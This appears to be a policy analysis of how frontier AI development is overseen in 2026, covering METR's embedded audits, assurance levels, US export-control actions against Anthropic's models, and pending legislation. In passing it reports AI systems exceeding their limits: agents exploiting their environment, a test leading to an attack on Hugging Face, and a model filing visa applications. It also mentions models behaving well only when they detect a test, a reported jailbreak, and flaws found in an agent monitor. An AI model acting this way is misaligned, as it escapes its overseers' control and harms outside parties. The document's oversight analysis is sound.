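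Press accounts correctly describe different parts of METR's right to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stresses that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. A company that cannot suppress a conclusion may still be able to remove most of the evidence for it, as Anthropic did within weeks.

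METR's team can inspect, ask questions and publish its findings, but it cannot stop a training run. Other companies have mostly promised less than Anthropic or been less specific. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Altman committed OpenAI to the same kind of access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and now have until 31 December to hire auditors.

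METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a short pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text these models produce before answering. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could include in the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report.

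### From the company to the regulator

AI companies draft their own risk assessments. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, with a section on what could go wrong as AI takes over more of the company's research, and also keeps a private version. For the August 2026 report, Anthropic gave METR the private version and a large amount of other unpublished data.

Outside evaluators' access to information varies between assessments. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. It relied primarily on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final wording. An evaluator that relies on a company's figures can notice inconsistencies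 in them but will have trouble noticing omissions.

The autumn assessment was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

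The public can read that conclusion but cannot check most of what led to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Without access to it, outside scientists cannot argue for a different one.

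Even the evidence that METR could publish is very open to interpretation. Bot Mutiny reports that on Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible explanations include that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A regulator deciding how quickly to act would want to know which explanation is correct.

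Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. This is better than the usual arrangement in auditing, in which companies pay their own auditors. But Anthropic can still withdraw access, which an evaluator needs even more than money.

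Gyges considers METR too close to Anthropic in other ways. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit. The criticism is fair but limited. Outsiders can't easily assess an evaluator's friendships, but METR's published work on Anthropic is not what one would expect from a captured evaluator.

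METR has disagreed with Anthropic at least twice. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the sample, questions and framing made the survey weak evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

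The second disagreement was partly about how to describe the amount by which AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known how close the estimate was to two without access to the private version.

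Neither disagreement obliged Anthropic to do anything. METR could demand reasons and publish its objections, which satisfies two parts of Rost's test for accountability, but it could not impose a consequence. Anthropic could have continued training immediately against METR's advice.

Outside evaluators' findings have almost no route to a regulator. METR works inside AI companies by private arrangement, and no law requires it to give officials its unredacted findings. California and the European AI Office get their reports from the companies themselves. Article 92 of the AI Act does let the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the company could not end their access because it disliked their findings.

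Anthropic's reason for its redactions doesn't justify keeping the material from officials. A method for training better models is valuable to a competitor, but a regulator bound to secrecy could read about it without using it or passing it on, provided the regulator could protect the files from theft. So regulators could receive the full version and the public a redacted one. Bills in Congress that would give verification organisations a legal role will have to specify who gets which version.

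### Four levels of assurance

Outside checks differ so much that "audited" means little unless readers know what the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show these differences. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such checks, including METR and AVERI, so they know the work better than most but also have some interest in how it is classified.

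| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can conclude | What it cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; this is the best of current practice | Whether claims about a particular system hold up against that information | Whether the company withheld something important, or manages risk well as a whole |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole organisation | How well the company's systems and practices control its risks | Whether the company has successfully deceived the auditor |
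| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks; not yet feasible | Much the same as AAL-2, with greater confidence | That no significant deception has taken place |
| AAL-4 | Checks thoroughly enough to expose a company that is trying to mislead; not yet feasible | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | That an honest company's experiment is safe |

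Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 looks like AAL-1, since most of the evidence came from Anthropic. The embedded team is closer to AAL-2 because it can follow a question from one internal system to another, although six people cannot examine everything a frontier company does.

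The levels describe how much trust the auditor has to place in the company, so a high level does not mean the danger is low. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company is running a reckless experiment. The levels also may not cover deception by the model itself, which may behave well only because it has detected a test, even when the company is completely honest with its auditors. More access to the company's files may help auditors discover this, but the company may not know it either.

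Two parts of the proposal would be most useful to an authority that has to approve training runs. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as the products it sells. They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. OpenAI's agents learned to exploit their surroundings during training, so an audit at the start would have been out of date before the run ended.

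They are less sure how to pay for this. Companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors who want more work have a reason to be lenient. The paper recommends standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. It calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

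### What a bank supervisor has

Rosenbacke and colleagues think that even a good auditor is the wrong model, because an audit usually comes after the training run. They argue that Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out the three things that make bank supervision work: independent pay, an escalation ladder and the power to act.

| | Bank supervisor | METR at Anthropic | What Rosenbacke and colleagues propose |
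|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | From the state or a levy | No payment from Anthropic, but free tokens | A pooled fund to which all participating companies contribute |
| Escalation | A question, then a warning, then an order | Publication, with redactions | A named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, each with a time limit |
| Power to act | Can freeze a product, block a dividend, demand more capital or withdraw a licence | None | Can halt a short, published list of actions |

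The list of actions would include starting a training run above a compute threshold, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

The criticism about pay applies only partly to METR, which takes no fee. The other two criticisms are harder to answer. Without a set of escalating measures, METR's main choice is between raising a concern privately and publishing it, and it may hesitate to publish a minor concern if it could lose access by doing so. A bank supervisor uses the milder measures constantly, and the bank takes even a mild letter seriously because both sides know that stronger measures can follow.

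Companies could set this up by contract, without waiting for a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that American bank supervision began similarly, when the New York clearing house examined its own member banks and suspended or expelled those that failed. But they admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A company that would lose years of work if stopped could withdraw from the agreement or move the work abroad. Companies may also be unwilling to be the first to sign, so the power would take effect only once enough of them had signed.

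A contract also raises a legitimacy problem, because it would give a private group the power to stop a major company's work without the people exposed to the risk having any say in choosing that group. The contract might well make everyone safer, but it would leave the final say with people the public cannot remove, on terms the companies had agreed to.

### Credit Suisse and the 737 MAX

Banking is also an awkward precedent because supervisors with all three of these advantages have failed. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about Credit Suisse for years. Its income did not depend on the bank's goodwill, and it had broad powers and used many of them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023, and FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening.

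If FINMA lacked the right powers, the lesson for AI is to give the authority better ones. But FINMA may have had enough power and held back, in which case more powers would not have helped. This second possibility seems more worrying for AI. Revoking a large bank's licence can cause the panic that the supervisor wants to prevent, so the supervisor always has a reason to try another warning first. An official considering whether to halt a training run worth billions of dollars will face a similar temptation to delay, strengthened by the argument that a foreign competitor will go ahead anyway.

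An authority can halt a single AI training run for two weeks without closing the company, which is easier than withdrawing a licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a supervisor to record its decisions not to act, and want someone to review them. The most important supervisory decisions about Credit Suisse were decisions not to act. A regulator that had to explain in writing why it let a run go ahead despite a warning would find it harder to drift into inaction.

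The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates a different failure. The Federal Aviation Administration made the final decision to certify the aircraft but relied on Boeing's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software reacted to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The regulator had the legal power to keep the aircraft on the ground, but it relied too heavily on Boeing's account of the aircraft to know that it should.

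An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position. It would start with fewer experts than the companies, and the companies would offer to do the tests themselves. Embedded evaluators improve on Boeing's arrangement because they do not work for the company they evaluate. They can still depend on that company for their evidence, as METR mostly did with Mythos 5.1.

Regulators can reasonably delegate testing, since none could repeat every test a frontier company runs. But a regulator needs to be able to repeat any test it chooses, without telling the company in advance which tests those will be. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's new role that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

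### Time to build and time to check

Even a supervisor with money, powers and good evidence would be of little use if it finished its work too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish two figures for each generation of model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it set in advance. The review must cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

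Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and outside evaluators need four months to check each one. The evaluators keep up. If AI speeds up development so that a new model is ready every three months, but a check still takes four, they fall behind. They finish checking the first of these models four months after it is ready, the second five months after, and the fourth seven months after, by which time the company has finished the sixth. A second team would clear the backlog, but each report would still arrive after the next model was ready.

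Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished work "review debt". They consider it more important than the ratio between the two times, because a review's length does not determine its quality. They want each company to state in advance which checks it must complete before its next major step, and to keep to that rule. A company could publish the figures and its rule on its own, but making the rule binding would require a contract or a law, since a company that bound only itself would fall behind its competitors.

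Companies would have an incentive to manipulate both figures, for example by starting the building clock late, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to keep the clocks and the raw records. They also want the building clock broken into stages, which is essential for risky training experiments. If staff start using a model for AI research two months before it is ready for release, the checkers have two months less than the headline figure.

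METR's reviews give a rough idea of how long checking takes now. On 5 November, METR published its opinion on the state of Anthropic's models as of 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. That gap doesn't measure review time exactly, because METR had other work at Anthropic during that period and was waiting for a report that Anthropic published only in August. Sixteen weeks is still longer than the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei would like the law to require before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

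### Safety cases as a basis for approval

Many proposals for slowing AI development assume that an outsider can judge whether a model is safe enough. The company would present a safety case and, if auditors found it unconvincing, would have to stop until it had addressed their concerns. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026, published by the AI Futures Project) argues that this process would probably become a rubber stamp.

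Westover's main reason is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. With no agreed standard, auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies with a great deal of money at stake pressed them hard for approval. Westover expects the auditors to give way and the companies to carry on much as before, but with official approval. He also worries about favouritism, since auditors could easily treat two companies differently without clear rules.

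An auditor's approval might be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 models in every 100 are dangerous. Auditors who can barely tell the difference approve 81 of the 90 safe models and 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. About 9 per cent of the approved models are then dangerous, barely below the 10 per cent among all models. If the auditors approved only one of the dangerous models, the figure would be about 1.2 per cent. A weak audit could even do harm, because customers and officials might become less careful once they saw the approval.

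Westover has a second objection that would hold even if the auditors were perfect. He imagines a magic box that shows whether deploying a model in a certain way would cause direct harm. A rule that relied only on the box would not cover the risk of somebody stealing the model, or the recipe for making it, before deployment. It might also stop development too late. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

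Defenders of safety cases have a good reply to this second objection: the case can be required earlier and made broader. Safety cases don't have to be limited to deployment. A regulator could require one before a company starts a large run or uses a new model in AI research, and could refuse permission if the company's security was too weak. The audits that Brundage and colleagues describe already cover security and internal use.

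They also have a reply to the first objection, although it is less complete. If nobody can show that a dangerous model is safe, an honest auditor should say no. The rule puts the burden of proof on the company, so it would produce a rubber stamp only if auditors approved arguments that did not convince them. METR's review of the February Risk Report suggests that this is not inevitable. METR examined a company's written argument, found that it did not support its conclusion, and said so in public. Having the argument in writing helped because METR could point to the particular survey it thought was too weak to support the conclusion.

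That review, however, did not delay any training. The pressure on METR would have been far greater if its verdict had delayed Anthropic by several months, and Anthropic might have looked for another auditor. The disagreement with Westover therefore depends less on the logic of safety cases than on whether auditors could withstand that pressure. As in banking, auditors are more likely to withstand it if they have secure funding and the company did not choose them and cannot dismiss them, though Credit Suisse is a reason to doubt that this would be enough.

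Westover prefers blunter rules for now, such as forbidding companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they use for that research. An inspector could check compliance with either rule without deciding whether a model is safe. However, such rules would slow harmless work as well as dangerous work, and someone would still have to decide what happens once a model is six months old. Westover accepts that governments will eventually need to assess risk, and he wants a science of risk assessment to develop in the meantime.

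*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) starts from a similar view of the science but draws a different conclusion about outside evaluators. Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control are currently too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend more of their effort producing their own evidence. METR has done some work of this kind. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities, a finding that is useful even if nobody has written a safety case.

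Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists without a stake in the companies can reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Six weeks after she wrote this, METR published its assessment of Anthropic without most of the key evidence. An authority with a right to the full evidence could do better, but it would have to decide what to do when the evidence was inconclusive, as it often will be. A permit system based on safety cases would delay the training run in that situation. Under a stop-order system, officials would have to show that the run was dangerous, and they may be no better at this than companies are at showing that a run is safe.

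## The US government's control of AI releases without a statute

METR can criticise a decision by Anthropic but cannot reverse it. The US executive branch can reverse one, and did so in June 2026 when it made the company withdraw its two most advanced models within days of their launch. Congress had passed no law for licensing AI models, and President Trump had signed an order ten days earlier disclaiming any such system. By the end of the month, OpenAI was holding back its own new model until officials agreed to a wider release.

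### A voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company kept it from wide release. Within weeks, an administration that had opposed AI regulation was considering advance approval of models. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, spoke of requiring models to be "proven safe" before release, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then softened his statement (Castro, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump postponed signing an order in late May and signed a nearly identical one on 2 June. An important change, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), was the cut in the maximum time for government review from 90 days to 30; some people in the industry had wanted 14.

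The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a three-stage review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. Trump set no standard that a model must meet and gave officials no power to reject one. He also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models, and gave nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

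Trump had little choice about the disclaimer, because a compulsory permit scheme needs authority from Congress. The online law journal Just Security points out that he invoked no statute that could supply it. In May, Hatheway (2026) had objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences would not be meaningful oversight. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department found a way to impose a consequence under export law.

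### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June. The Miami Herald, citing a person close to the company, reported that the government had tested the model and approved its release. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

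Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

The evidence behind the directive is disputed. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, relays reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave access to Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.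 Anthropic (2026) later reproduced the demonstration with other models, including several of its own older ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, shutting down Fable denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the finding down, and officials may have had evidence they did not share.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks and said it "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body, and said that no other department had formally reviewed the letter. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Commerce does not need their agreement to send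 a letter of this kind.

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, citing progress in the talks and adequate safeguards against "diversion risks", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Users regained access on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then the company had trained a new filter, with the government's help, to block the reported technique.

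While the models were offline, it was unclear who could restore them. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations and asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what would end the restriction, and which official would decide.

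### Is using a model an export?

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Lutnick's legal position was shaky. He cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, but his letter covered every foreign national and identified no military use. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

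A more basic difficulty is that export law covers the transfer of technology. If a company gives controlled source code to a foreign national in the United States, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's code or weights. Commerce has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also does not count sharing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

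Commerce would probably reply that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this, so it would struggle to argue that access gives nothing away. Commerce's argument is still weak, because source code can also be recovered from object code, and Commerce does not treat that possibility as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favorable to the government, finding its legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Anthropic, which knew far more about the evidence, chose to comply and negotiate.

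### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think such a process should "become the long-term default", and Altman told his followers that the limited launch was bad news. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

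Because officials had only made a request, they needed no legal power and owed nobody an explanation, and OpenAI had no decision to appeal. OpenAI could formally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order.

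This is the best evidence that the review is voluntary in name only. The order gives the NSA a way to check models, export law gives Commerce a way to stop them, and Kessler told Congress that companies should consider the two together. The progressive Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described a "de facto involuntary" approval regime on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

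The rules of this regime are not public, so outsiders can't tell how officials choose trusted partners or what they do when a model performs badly in their tests. The administration reportedly completed the framework for reviewing models in early August and declined to publish it. On 9 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump to release it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to give details.

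### The White House Accord

In the autumn the administration turned to promises that companies would carry out themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

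On 3 December the companies agreed deadlines for these commitments with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, by which date the companies also "aim" to have had an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit has not started.

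Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to give the Accord legal force. In mid-October, the task force formally began a 120-day inquiry into how the government should handle AI, so the inquiry should end around mid-February. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects, including "model control and accountability".

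| Step | Who decided | Legal power | Evidence | Published reasons | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | President Trump | General presidential authority | Concern about AI hacking | A general statement of purpose | The order creates none |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Export Control Reform Act | Unpublished government assessment and a reported jailbreak | None at the time | A licence application, talks or a lawsuit |
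| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June to 8 July | Unnamed officials asked and OpenAI agreed | None, as it was a request | OpenAI's preview of the model | None | None, as there was no order |
| Testing framework, August | Agencies named in the June order | The June order | Classified cyber tests | None | Unknown, as the text is secret |
| Accord, 29 September, with dates set on 3 December | The companies and the White House | None, as it is voluntary | To come from the companies and auditors they hire | A public list of commitments | None, as nothing is binding |

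### What control of release leaves out

The arrangement starts late for anyone worried about risky training experiments. The 30 days of review come before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so a model that never leaves the company need not go through it. A developer can ask the government to classify a model still under development, but doesn't have to. The tests also measure cyber abilities, and a model that is poor at hacking could still be dangerous to use for building its successor.

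Government control of releases does not cover experiments inside a company. In the summer, the government was supervising the release of GPT-5.6 while a test elsewhere in OpenAI led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June, the day before its staff decided not to stop the test. News that officials had cleared GPT-5.6 came on 8 July, the day the main attack began.

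Export controls do apply within a company in one respect. Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. This may have been the strongest part of his legal case, since the Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. An order like this could disrupt a training run by removing some of the people who work on it. But a team of citizens and permanent residents could continue the same experiment, because the law's restrictions depend on who handles the technology, not on what the experiment might do.

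Delaying a release may make internal deployment more attractive. While customers could not use Fable 5, the order did not stop Anthropic's American researchers from using it to develop the next model. If reviews took longer, companies' internal models would get further ahead of the models outsiders had seen.

Officials have begun to pay attention to what happens during testing, but only after incidents. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

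The Accord's internal controls come closer to addressing the problem. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did in July. The controls could prevent some accidents if companies apply them to tests as well as products. The companies would still decide how strict the controls are and when a warning is serious enough to stop a test. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more visibility into internal deployment.

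### Secrecy, favouritism and retaliation

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, considers the present system worse than making AI companies seek approval as drug companies do, even though he writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and opposes such a requirement. A drug regulator follows a known procedure, must decide on technical grounds, and answers to Congress. Nobody outside the administration and the companies knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous on 12 June or safe enough on 30 June.

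Secrecy makes the charge of retaliation impossible to settle. In February the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Four months later another department took the company's best products off the market, on evidence that Anthropic says applied equally to its competitors. This looks suspicious, but OpenAI had no such feud and also had to hold a model back two weeks later, and Lutnick dropped the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. Still, the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, whereas it sent Anthropic an order after its products were already out. If Lutnick had good grounds for that difference, publishing them would have been the easiest way to protect his decision from suspicion.

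The concern about favouritism is mostly hypothetical. The government helps choose who gets early access to models that can find flaws in other people's software. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor that the president's family had invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but under a secret framework, outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

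Castro warned in May that companies needing permission would compete on "regulatory positioning" as well as technical merit, and large companies are better placed to do that. Anthropic's main products were offline for two and a half weeks while it held talks with the Commerce Department, and an interruption that long might have ruined a start-up. But so far only two of the largest developers have had to hold models back, and small companies whose models fall below the NSA's threshold don't have to go through the review. Large companies' advantage will probably matter more if smaller ones reach that threshold and have to learn unwritten rules that the leaders helped to shape.

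### The case for acting within days

The best defence of Lutnick's letter is that nobody else could have acted in time. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials seem to have feared, attackers could have used it immediately on a model available to hundreds of millions of people. No statute let an agency recall an AI model, and Congress could not have passed one over a weekend. Christakis accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the executive may need to act against a dangerous model and that another administration might have done the same.

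This argument justifies a quick decision but is a much weaker defence of what followed. Officials had a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but not to withhold the details from Anthropic, which needed them to repair the model, or from a court or congressional committee able to keep secrets. An emergency order could lapse after a fixed period unless officials justified it to such a court or committee. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give pre-release approval a basis in statute.

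Castro would oppose a statutory version too, because he expects advance approval to be slow. He points out that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. The wait for GPT-5.6 was twelve days, but that is one case, and the wait may have been short partly because officials held no hearing, published no reasons and faced no appeal. They may also have checked very little. Outsiders cannot tell how thorough the review was without the framework or any account of the tests.

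## Three bills in the US Congress for a regulator with power to block

Three bills in Congress would replace these improvised controls with a statute that settles who may stop a frontier model, on what grounds, and how the company can appeal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

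The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, but President Trump could still veto anything they pass.

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, and a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

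In the table, a dash marks a point that the comparison by Hashim and colleagues leaves open.

| | FRONTIER Act (procedures and dates from the July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce on blocking, CAISI on limits to development |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for richer developers | Advanced models | Frontier models |
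| Stages controlled | Training, internal deployment and release, but only in an emergency | Release | Internal deployment and release, plus limits on development |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standard for blocking | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | No release without approval | Unacceptable danger, judged against government safety standards |
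| Time limit on a block | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable | — | — |
| Appeal | Fast hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | — | Sponsors promise "due process" |
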